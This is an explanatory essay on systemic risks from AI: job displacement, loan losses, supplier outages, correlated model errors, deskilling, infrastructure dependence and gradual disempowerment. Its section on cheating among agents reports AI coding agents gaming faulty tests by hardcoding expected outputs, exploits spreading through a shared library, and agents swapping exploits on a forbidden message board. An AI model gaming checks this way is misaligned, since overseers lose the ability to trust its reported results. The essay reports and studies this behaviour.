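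History partly supports Citrini. In Britain between about 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by almost half while real wages rose by only about an eighth. The economist Robert Allen named this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Allen sees a similar pause in the United States and Britain since the early 1970s. But spending did not collapse in either period. In the first, owners invested much of their profit in factories and later railways, as technology companies now invest in data centres. Workers could still face decades of stagnant pay in a growing economy.

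### What happened to workers displaced in the past

The best evidence on large, sudden job losses concerns Chinese imports. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compares 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Places that made goods such as furniture and toys faced far more Chinese competition than others. Changes in American demand could also have affected imports, so the researchers used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the effect of China's own growth.

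Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. It also reduced wage income by about $550 a year per adult, while government payments rose by only about $58 per person. In a later study with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they estimated the total loss between 1999 and 2011 at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs. Autor, Dorn and Hanson reported in 2021 that the most exposed places still had lower employment in 2019, although the surge in imports had ended around 2010.

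These findings undermine the idea that displaced workers soon move to other jobs or towns, but they are weaker evidence for a national slump. The method compares places with one another, so it cannot measure gains that all of them shared, such as cheaper goods. In addition, US unemployment was below 5% in 2006 and 2007, after years of competition from China. Losing about 200,000 jobs a year can ruin towns that depend on making furniture without causing a recession in a country as large as the US.

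Telephone exchanges are a closer match for AI because a machine took over most of one occupation. Operators once connected calls by hand, and in the 1920s the job employed about 2% of American working women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of its network, one city at a time. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross used these differences in timing to compare cities before and after the change.

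After a city automated its telephone exchanges, the number of young women working as operators there fell by 50% to 80%. Young women who reached working age later were just as likely to have jobs, because secretarial work, restaurants and other fields employed more of them. But ten years after the automation, women who had been operators when it happened were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paid work or out of work.

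Both studies suggest that an economy can recover while many of the people who lost their jobs do not. AI could prevent that economic recovery if it also took over the work that displaced people would move into. A language model can do much of the work of both telephone operators and secretaries, whereas the machines that connected telephone calls could not type letters.

### Jobs in late 2026

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Goldman counts 208,000 layoffs that employers have blamed on AI since May 2023, and 319,000 new jobs building data centres. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the layoffs blamed on AI are roughly 0.3% of the total since May 2023.

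*GAGI* (2026), a paper that proposes a new index of economic welfare, warns that counts like this one cover announced cuts and rely on employers' own explanations. The count could be too high, because companies may prefer to blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales, or too low, because it misses firms that simply stop hiring.

A hiring freeze would affect young workers first, and it seems to be affecting them already. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. The lab's first estimate, a year earlier, was 13%. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology may explain part of the gap. People of that age hold less than a tenth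 of all jobs, and only some of those jobs are highly exposed, so even a 19% shortfall barely changes national employment figures.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that people displaced from AI-exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find new work, and that those aged 35 and over are worst affected. This fits the experience of the telephone operators.

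National figures for November 2026 were weak but not alarming:

| US labour market, November 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Change in jobs | −6,000, against an expected gain of 90,000 |
| Revisions to September and October | −78,000 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work | 61.8% |
| Hourly pay over 12 months | +3.0% |

The figures come from PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) and Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The unemployment rate is low partly because it excludes people who have stopped looking for work. If another 0.5% of adults were looking and couldn't find work, the rate would be about 4.8%. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation, not AI.

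These data do not support the claim that AI is already causing mass unemployment. They don't refute the Citrini scenario either, because that scenario also has fairly low unemployment until 2027. In July, more than 200 economists and 16 Nobel laureates called for better measurement of AI's effects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'We are driving in the fog'*).

### How quickly could AI replace workers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, using it in products, and the slower process of changing how organisations work. Factories gained little from electricity for about 40 years, until their owners rebuilt them around electric motors. They also note that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5%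 of working hours.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that this pattern would break once AI could do most remote work. Firms had to build new factories to use electric motors, but they could give an AI worker an email account and the same instructions as a new employee. Until then, he expected adoption to look slow because firms would not rebuild their systems around tools that would soon be obsolete. He expected it to speed up suddenly afterwards.

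Adoption so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better, since AI's abilities have grown much faster than its effect on employment. But Aschenbrenner's argument also implies a slow start, so the two views will be hard to tell apart until AI can handle whole jobs reliably. Hospitals, courts and banks will probably remain slow to adopt AI because mistakes there have serious consequences and somebody has to be legally responsible. Marketing agencies and software start-ups have fewer such reasons to wait.

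Computing power is another limit. If many firms replace staff at once, demand for computing will push up its price, and Citadel argues that replacement stops wherever AI becomes more expensive than people. A follow-up, *The Economics of Intelligence* (Flight, 2026), adds that the computing a task needs grows with the square of its complexity, so a task twice as complex needs four times as much. Higher computing costs would slow replacement, but perhaps not by much for routine work. In Citrini's scenario, the AI that replaces a $180,000 product manager costs $200 a month, so its price would have to rise 75-fold to match her salary. The $200 figure is invented, however, and real agents that work all day can cost far more.

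Even slow adoption could lead to a sudden shock. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects hiring and firing to stay low for another year. Suppose AI makes 0.9% of workers unnecessary each year, or about one in 11 over a decade. If firms put off the layoffs for five years and then made them all in a recession, unemployment would rise by up to 4.5 percentage points, for example from 4% to 8.5%, on top of the usual increase.

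AI therefore seems more likely to deepen a recession that starts for another reason, such as a fall in AI share prices, than to start one through layoffs. Staff whom a firm no longer strictly needs still earn and spend wages. Their spending is an economic buffer that nobody records, and AI would use it up.

### Would the loans fail?

Citrini's $13 trillion is the size of the whole US mortgage market, not the likely loss. If borrowers defaulted on 5% of the debt and lenders lost 30% of each defaulted loan, the loss would be about $200 billion. Even in a disaster, with defaults at 20% and losses of 40%, it would be about $1 trillion, less than half of what banks wrote off after 2007. Federal agencies and government-backed companies guarantee roughly two-thirds of American mortgages, so taxpayers would bear much of the loss instead of banks.

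Even in the scenario, mortgage arrears in June 2028 are well below their 2008 level. Well-paid borrowers usually have savings and can often sell their homes for more than they owe, which gives them time if they lose their jobs. But a house in San Francisco would be harder to sell if many other owners in the city had lost the same kind of job.

The scenario is more convincing about loans to software companies. In it, private credit funds, which lend to companies but are not banks, hold about $2.5 trillion of loans. The large fund managers have 7% to 13% of their assets in software. If 13% of all the loans lost half their value, the loss would be about $160 billion. Investors cannot withdraw quickly from most such funds, so there would be no run like the one in 2008. But Citrini notes that some of the money comes from life insurers, which regulators could force to raise capital or sell assets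 at a bad time. Governments would have months to respond, rather than the days they had in 2008.

### Lost taxes and the test of 2020

Taxes on wages bring in most of the US government's revenue. In the scenario, labour's share of output falls from 56% to 46%. If the government collects 30 cents from an extra dollar of wages and 15 cents from an extra dollar of profit, this shift from wages to profits would cost it 1.5% of output a year, or about $480 billion, even if output did not fall. Governments could recover the money by taxing profits more, though companies can move profits abroad more easily than workers can move their wages.

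Existing unemployment benefits would replace little of a well-paid worker's income. California has long paid at most $450 a week, usually for up to 26 weeks, which comes to $11,700, or 6.5% of the product manager's old salary. Legislatures would have to approve larger benefits to replace more of that income.

Governments and central banks responded very quickly to the pandemic in 2020. The US Congress passed a package worth about $2 trillion in late March, which added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and funded payments of $1,200, the first of which reached bank accounts about two weeks later. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero and bought roughly $1.5 trillion of government bonds in two months. Britain announced a scheme to pay up to 80% of the wages of staff whom employers kept on without work, and opened it a month later.

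U.S. unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020, far above the 10.2% in Citrini's scenario, but households' total disposable income rose that spring. Poverty, on a measure that counts government aid, fell from almost 12% to about 9% over the year. Government payments broke the cycle in which lost wages reduced spending and lower spending led to more lost wages.

Some of the money arrived late or was poorly targeted. Some states' benefit offices ran decades-old software, and many applicants waited weeks or months for payment. Autor and colleagues later estimated that only a quarter to a third of the money from the main small-business loan programme went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022, though economists disagree about how much of that came from the support and how much from shortages.

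A wave of AI layoffs would differ from the 2020 layoffs mainly in how long it lasted. Most people who lost work in 2020 could return to similar jobs, but workers replaced by AI might need help for years. Paying $600 a week to about 15 million people, or one in 11 American workers, would cost around $470 billion a year, or 1.5% of output. Rich countries can afford that, but they would eventually have to raise taxes rather than keep borrowing.

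Central banks would also have a harder job than in 2020. Fornaro and Wolf find that rapid automation can raise inflation at first. Real wages would have to fall to keep everyone employed, and because employers rarely cut pay in money terms, that would happen through higher prices. Later, weak demand could push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, and central banks have little power to cut rates that far. Fornaro and Wolf suggest cutting taxes on labour, which makes workers cheaper to employ and leaves them more to spend.

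Poorer countries have less room to borrow. In Citrini's scenario, AI coding tools destroy much of India's $200 billion a year in computing exports, and the rupee falls 18% in four months. India would be unable to tax the American companies that had taken over the work, and would have to pay for benefits while its currency fell.

If governments responded as they did in 2020, even a slump as deep as Citrini's would probably rank no higher than a crisis on the four-step scale. US unemployment also reached 10% in 2009, and food, power and public order held up. A breakdown would require governments to leave mass unemployment in place for years, as happened in Greece, where the rate passed 27%. In 2020 nearly everyone feared the same virus, but people who gain from AI would have more reason to resist paying for relief, and workers whom employers no longer need could have less influence over government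 decisions.

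## Dependence on a few AI systems

When a firm replaces staff with AI, it goes from depending on many people, who fall ill or make mistakes on different days, to depending on one supplier that its competitors may also use. The AI may well be more reliable than the staff, but if it fails, every firm that relies on it loses it at the same time.

### Ten firms and one supplier

Suppose ten firms each face a 1% chance that their AI system will fail in a given month.

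| Arrangement | Chance of any failure in a month | Chance that all ten firms fail together | Average number of firms that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate systems | 9.6% | One in 100 billion billion | 0.1 |
| Two systems with five firms each | 2% | One in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| One shared system | 1% | One in 100 | 0.1 |

When ten firms share a system, fewer months have failures, but each failure stops all ten firms. This happens about once in eight years on average. Sharing therefore looks safer if one counts only the number of months with failures.

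Losing all ten firms at once is probably much worse than losing them one at a time, as with banks that hold the same assets. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the number of firms that fail together, so that ten failures do a hundred times as much harm as one. The average damage is then about nine times higher with one shared system than with ten separate ones, so the shared system would have to fail about one-ninth as often to do no more damage on average. That is possible, since a large supplier can afford better engineers than ten small firms can. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) notes that AI could likewise make fewer errors than the people it replaces and still cause larger accidents.

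### AI outages in 2025 and 2026

Outages of AI services have become common. Ookla, a company that collects users' complaints about online services, counted the days on which an AI service drew more than ten times its median number of daily complaints in the United States. Four leading services had a total of six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to a summary of Ookla's report in IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*.

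Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Google's Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. Claude was gaining users very quickly, and a service with more users gets more complaints from the same fault. The figures are therefore better evidence of problems caused by one company's rapid growth than of a general decline in reliability. They still matter to the firms that had come to depend on Claude during those months.

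On 3 September 2026, several services had trouble at once. The times below come from Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*.

| Service | Start (US Eastern time) | End |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 09:26 | 12:16 |
| Grok | 09:30 | Shortly after 13:00 |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 10:43 | 12:55 |
| Gemini (Google has not confirmed a fault) | About 10:45 | About 11:15 |

For about an hour and a half, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all failing for at least some users. Nobody has found a common cause, and chance is a reasonable explanation if outages are frequent enough. If each of the three had one three-hour outage a month, starting at a random time in American working hours, all three outages would overlap about once in 120 years. If each had one a week, all three would overlap about every year and a half.

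Another possibility is that the outages helped cause one another. Tauschek suggests that people and programs may have overloaded other services by switching to them when their usual one failed. ChatGPT's trouble did begin more than an hour after Claude's, but OpenAI has not said what caused it.

When one AI supplier fails, the others can become overloaded, as power lines can. If two equal suppliers each use 70% of their capacity and one fails, the other would need 140% of its capacity to carry the full load. To survive the loss of either, each would have to leave half its capacity idle. Three equal suppliers would each have to leave a third idle, which is still a lot while computing power for AI is expensive. Programs that automatically repeat failed requests add more load.

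Separate suppliers may also depend on the same supplier further down the chain, as Toyota's did in 2011. In June 2025, a faulty update stopped many Google Cloud services for about three hours. Several services from Cloudflare, a separate company, failed too, because one of its storage systems relied on an outside supplier that the fault had hit. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted services including ChatGPT, Slack and Snapchat. A firm that buys from two AI companies should therefore check which cloud, network and login services they share.

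### Do different models make the same mistakes?

AI systems can also fail together while running normally, by giving the same wrong answer. Suppose a hospital asks three models whether a dose is safe and follows the majority. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single model.

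Real models share some of their errors, but not all. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 exam questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warns that it makes AI less useful for checking other AI.

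Part of this trend may come from errors in the exams. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake, and this happens more often with accurate models. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the source of Kim and colleagues' data, contained an error of some kind. For a model that scores 90%, wrong keys on 5% of the questions could account for half of its apparent mistakes.

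AI systems also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions about future events. Some of this correlation would be expected among any sensible forecasters, because they are all wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. A comparison with independent human forecasters would show how much of it is peculiar to AI.

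*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Shared errors only partly explain the vote's low score, because the weaker models also pulled it down.

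Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors would affect job applicants. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had judged independently and 75% if they had all used the same model. Using different models therefore removed most of the problem, though far from all of it. Some of the 20% were presumably poor candidates whom any good recruiter would reject. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that someone who applies to several providers may in effect get little more than a single try.

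### Cheating that spreads between agents

Shared errors are a common-mode failure, but AI agents that work together can also pass faults to one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by writing code that artificially produced the expected answer, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

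In one experiment, AI agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, where agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still copied it, probably because the cheat showed them how to pass.

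Vaid then built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network was instructed to cheat, and 64 always submitted correct code. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty.

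The planted cheater cannot have been the only source of the cheating. Its six neighbours were about 3% of the agents who were free to choose, so most of the first 11% to cheat must have copied someone else or started on their own. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after merely seeing six honest teammates fail the test.

The result also depends heavily on the model. All the agents in the networks ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, got a similar result with two smaller Claude models. Mawer put an approved cheat into a small program and asked for a repair 200 times. No run copied the cheat, but none of the 80 runs that had it in their code removed it. A population with several kinds of model would therefore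 probably have a lower branching number than one made up only of the model most prone to cheating. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in Vaid's networks followed the rule, so the cheating did not become a lasting habit there.

Similar things have happened outside such controlled experiments. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind account of 100 agents working on 71 mathematics problems. They had solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the program that graded the answers. A way to exploit the flaw spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test exchanged exploits on a message board they were not supposed to have. But according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways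 to cheat, so it is unclear how much the board changed their behaviour.

None of this did much harm to the public. Similar cheating would be more serious among agents that approve insurance claims or inspect repairs, where a shortcut that passes an automatic check could spread to thousands of cases before a person looked at one. Vaid's results suggest that supervisors should remove a cheat from the shared record instead of just marking it as rejected, and should tell every agent about the faulty check.

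### Losing the skills to manage without AI

People usually take over when a machine fails, but they can do so only if they still have the skills. The best-known study of AI and skill loss, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started to use AI in colonoscopy. The AI highlights adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% in the colonoscopies they did without AI.

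The study cannot show that AI caused the drop of six percentage points in three months, though a drop that large would be alarming. The centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, below their earlier rate without it. Randomised trials have usually found that AI raises detection, so something besides skill had probably changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients. The estimate of the drop is also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

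Studies of other jobs suggest that some skills fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automatic systems switched off. The pilots' ability to handle the controls was mostly intact, but many had trouble keeping track of the plane's position or working out which instrument had failed. If that holds more widely, control-room operators might remember how to work the switches but have trouble judging when to use them.

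New workers may never learn the skills. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested ChatGPT-style tutors with nearly a thousand secondary-school students practising mathematics in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did much better while practising, but when they lost access to it, they scored 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. If an organisation's juniors never learn to work without AI, nobody there will be able to take over from it once the older staff retire.

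In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) extend the worry about lost skills to whole societies and call the result "enfeeblement". There is little evidence for this. People have lost many skills without much harm, including mental arithmetic and reading paper maps, because pocket calculators and satellite navigation rarely fail for long. The skills worth protecting are those that people would need during an outage. Airlines already make pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and doctors could practise on recorded colonoscopies without putting patients at risk.

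### AI in power, water and communications

The danger is greatest where AI helps run the services it depends on. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI is becoming essential to running power grids, transport and communications in the United States. AI in turn needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications.

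Dependence on a few AI systems can slow a recovery as well as spread a failure. Suppose a utility can restore a tenth of its grid each hour when AI plans the repairs, but only a twenty-fifth by hand. A blackout that also cuts off the AI would then last 25 hours instead of 10. When a maintenance command cut off Facebook's network in October 2021, Tauschek notes, it also disabled internal tools, which delayed the repair. In 2025, Portugal needed power plants that could start without outside electricity, and a utility that relies on AI similarly needs a way to plan repairs without AI.

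AI systems that each behave sensibly could also disturb a grid by acting at the same time. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a smart grid in which AI agents that trade electricity follow one another. If 100,000 homes had five-kilowatt batteries and all their agents began charging when the price dropped, demand would jump by 500 megawatts. Grid operators have already seen larger sudden drops in demand when data centres disconnected.

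Pendleton and colleagues compare the present to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed them to attacks that utilities still struggle to stop. They think the stakes are higher now. An AI error at a bank may cause a needless fraud alert, but one in a control system could leave a town without water. AI is also gradually replacing workers, which leaves fewer people who could step in.

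They mainly propose applying the practices that engineers already use when they add a risky technology to an essential system, and doing so before AI is too embedded to change cheaply. They argue that the AI boom can fund this work, which seems right. If AI infrastructure costs $5 trillion over five years, as the Bank of England estimated, 1% of that would pay for $50 billion of backups and testing. But Manheim's public-good argument suggests that many companies will spend too little unless governments or customers require more.

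In a separate article, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that AI runs on. A regulator might, for example, list every waterworks and hospital that relies on the same data centre, then have them work for an afternoon without it. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) treats uninterrupted computing as a matter of national security, because disruptions at data centres could set off failures elsewhere. ARI (2026), a policy paper from an American advocacy group, proposes that the government designate AI as critical infrastructure and that companies and officials share information better.

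Designation could protect data centres from attack without making anyone less dependent on them. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) address dependence more directly in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*. They argue that AI should have limited autonomy, with people sharing control, because it copes well with situations like those in its training data but struggles with cascading failures. For instance, a waterworks might let AI adjust pump speeds within a safe range but require an engineer to approve shutting off water to a district.

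### How AI could make societies more resilient

AI could also make essential services more resilient. Deloitte's *AI for infrastructure resilience* lists predictive maintenance, early warnings and flood simulations that help cities plan. McKinsey's *Stable, secure, and scalable* describes computer systems that reroute traffic before a server overloads and repair common faults automatically. Both firms sell advice on AI, so their optimistic claims need independent evidence.

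The support is strongest for early warning. Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2024 that an AI model could predict extreme floods on rivers without gauges up to five days ahead, about as reliably as the leading global system could on the day. Five days is enough time to move people, animals and medical supplies. Since February 2025, the European weather centre ECMWF has run an AI forecasting model alongside its older physics-based model. Because the two work differently, they are less likely to share a flaw than two copies of either.

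Rerouting works too, though it may not need advanced AI. Chattanooga, Tennessee, installed automatic switches that isolate a damaged stretch of power line and supply customers from another direction. During a storm in July 2012, the switches cut the number of customers without power from about 80,000 to under 40,000 within seconds. They follow fairly simple rules and do not depend on a distant data centre. AI can also find software flaws before attackers do, which helps if people can repair them quickly enough.

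The weak point is the engineers, who in McKinsey's account step in only for faults that are truly new. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains that automating the easy cases leaves operators to handle the hardest ones with the least practice. If an engineer used to handle 200 faults a year and now handles four, those four will include most of the dangerous ones. Keeping the automation and paying for drills is probably the best answer, since the other 196 faults are repaired faster.

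AI adds the most resilience to services that can continue without it. If an AI flood forecast fails to arrive, the town can still use the older forecast, as long as that is still running. But if nobody can operate a water system by hand, any AI failure leaves the system worse off than before it used AI, even if that happens only once in ten years.

### Small harms that weaken a society

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks dependence and other modest harms could lead to catastrophe even without a superintelligent AI. She distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, from "accumulative" ones, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights gradually make a society less resilient. A shock it could once have survived, such as a cyberattack on power grids, then causes it to collapse.

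Bales sets out a closely related argument in three claims: that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will make one another much worse, and that together they will be bad enough to cause or amount to a catastrophe. Bales assumes that AI does not develop insatiable goals, that no single actor dominates the world, and that change is slow enough for people to follow.

Most of the argument depends on how fast societies repair themselves, as a simple model shows. In the model, full resilience is 100 points. AI harms remove 5 points a year, and society repairs a fixed share of the accumulated damage each year.

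| Share of the damage repaired each year | Where the damage levels off | Resilience left |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 | 80 |
| 10% | 50 | 50 |
| 5% | 100 | 0 |

A society in the top row could survive a shock that requires 60 points of resilience, but societies in the other two rows could not. The interactions that worry Bales could move a society down the table. Disinformation, for example, might make people distrust the officials who are trying to restore hospitals after a cyberattack. If that cut the repair rate from 25% to 10%, the damage would eventually rise from 20 points to 50, even without any new kind of harm.

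The best objection to Kasirzadeh and Bales is that they give little reason to expect damage to accumulate faster than societies repair it. Banks added capital after 2008, Toyota built up stocks of chips after 2011, and CrowdStrike changed how it releases updates. Ukraine has kept its grid working through years of attacks. Bales deliberately sets aside AI's benefits, including better cyber defence, to study possible dangers. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether resilience will fall overall.

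The theory is also hard to test, for much the same reason as Cline's "perfect storm". It would be more useful if its supporters named things they expect to get worse over time, such as how long hospitals take to recover from cyberattacks, and then measured them. Bales claims only that the danger is plausible enough to deserve more study, and the evidence supports that claim.

### Institutions that stop needing people

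In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower failure that might involve no shock. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms need them as workers and customers, which gives both a reason to treat people decently. If AI did the work and fought the wars, and its owners paid the taxes, much of that reason would disappear.

This could happen without any AI seeking power. A firm that kept people in charge would lose business to faster rivals, and a government that restrained its AI industry might fall behind other countries. Firms that grew rich from AI could also lobby for laws that suited them, making it harder for voters to correct the economy. Anthropic predicts that some institutions will become "agent-only" where AI agents are faster or cheaper than people.

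Kulveit and colleagues point to states that get large revenues from oil. These governments need little tax from their citizens, and many give them little say in how they are governed. Norway is a counterexample, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs most of its people to work and pay taxes, so it is only a partial test of what would happen if a state needed hardly any of them.

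Another reason for doubt is that people can keep their influence after they stop being economically useful. Most pensioners no longer work, yet in many rich democracies they are among the most influential voters, because they own property and turn out at elections. Supporters of Kulveit's argument could reply that pensioners have allies with economic power, because workers expect to retire one day. If nearly everyone depended on AI for an income, they would have no such allies and would have to rely on the law alone.

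People might also use AI to protect themselves. If AI systems faithfully served their users, millions of people could ask them for advice on keeping their influence and for help organising to do so. That might not be enough if each person also had good reasons to hand over one more task, just as each firm has a reason to automate even when the industry loses customers. But the people being disempowered would be well advised, and many of them would object.

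Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) raise a more basic objection in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, that handing over tasks is not the same as losing control. People who delegate can keep the right to decide, alternative suppliers, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Showing permanent disempowerment would require evidence that authority had moved to AI, that people had lost real influence as a result, and that they had no realistic way to get it back. So far there is plenty of evidence that people are delegating more work, but very little that any of these three conditions has been met.

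Even full disempowerment might not count as a collapse on the four-step scale, since people could keep receiving food, electricity and medicine without having any say in how they were provided. It would become a collapse if the institutions stopped providing for people. Recovery would depend partly on the skills and backups people had kept. For example, a parliament could vote to take AI out of the tax office, but the vote would achieve little if nobody in the office still knew how to assess a tax return.
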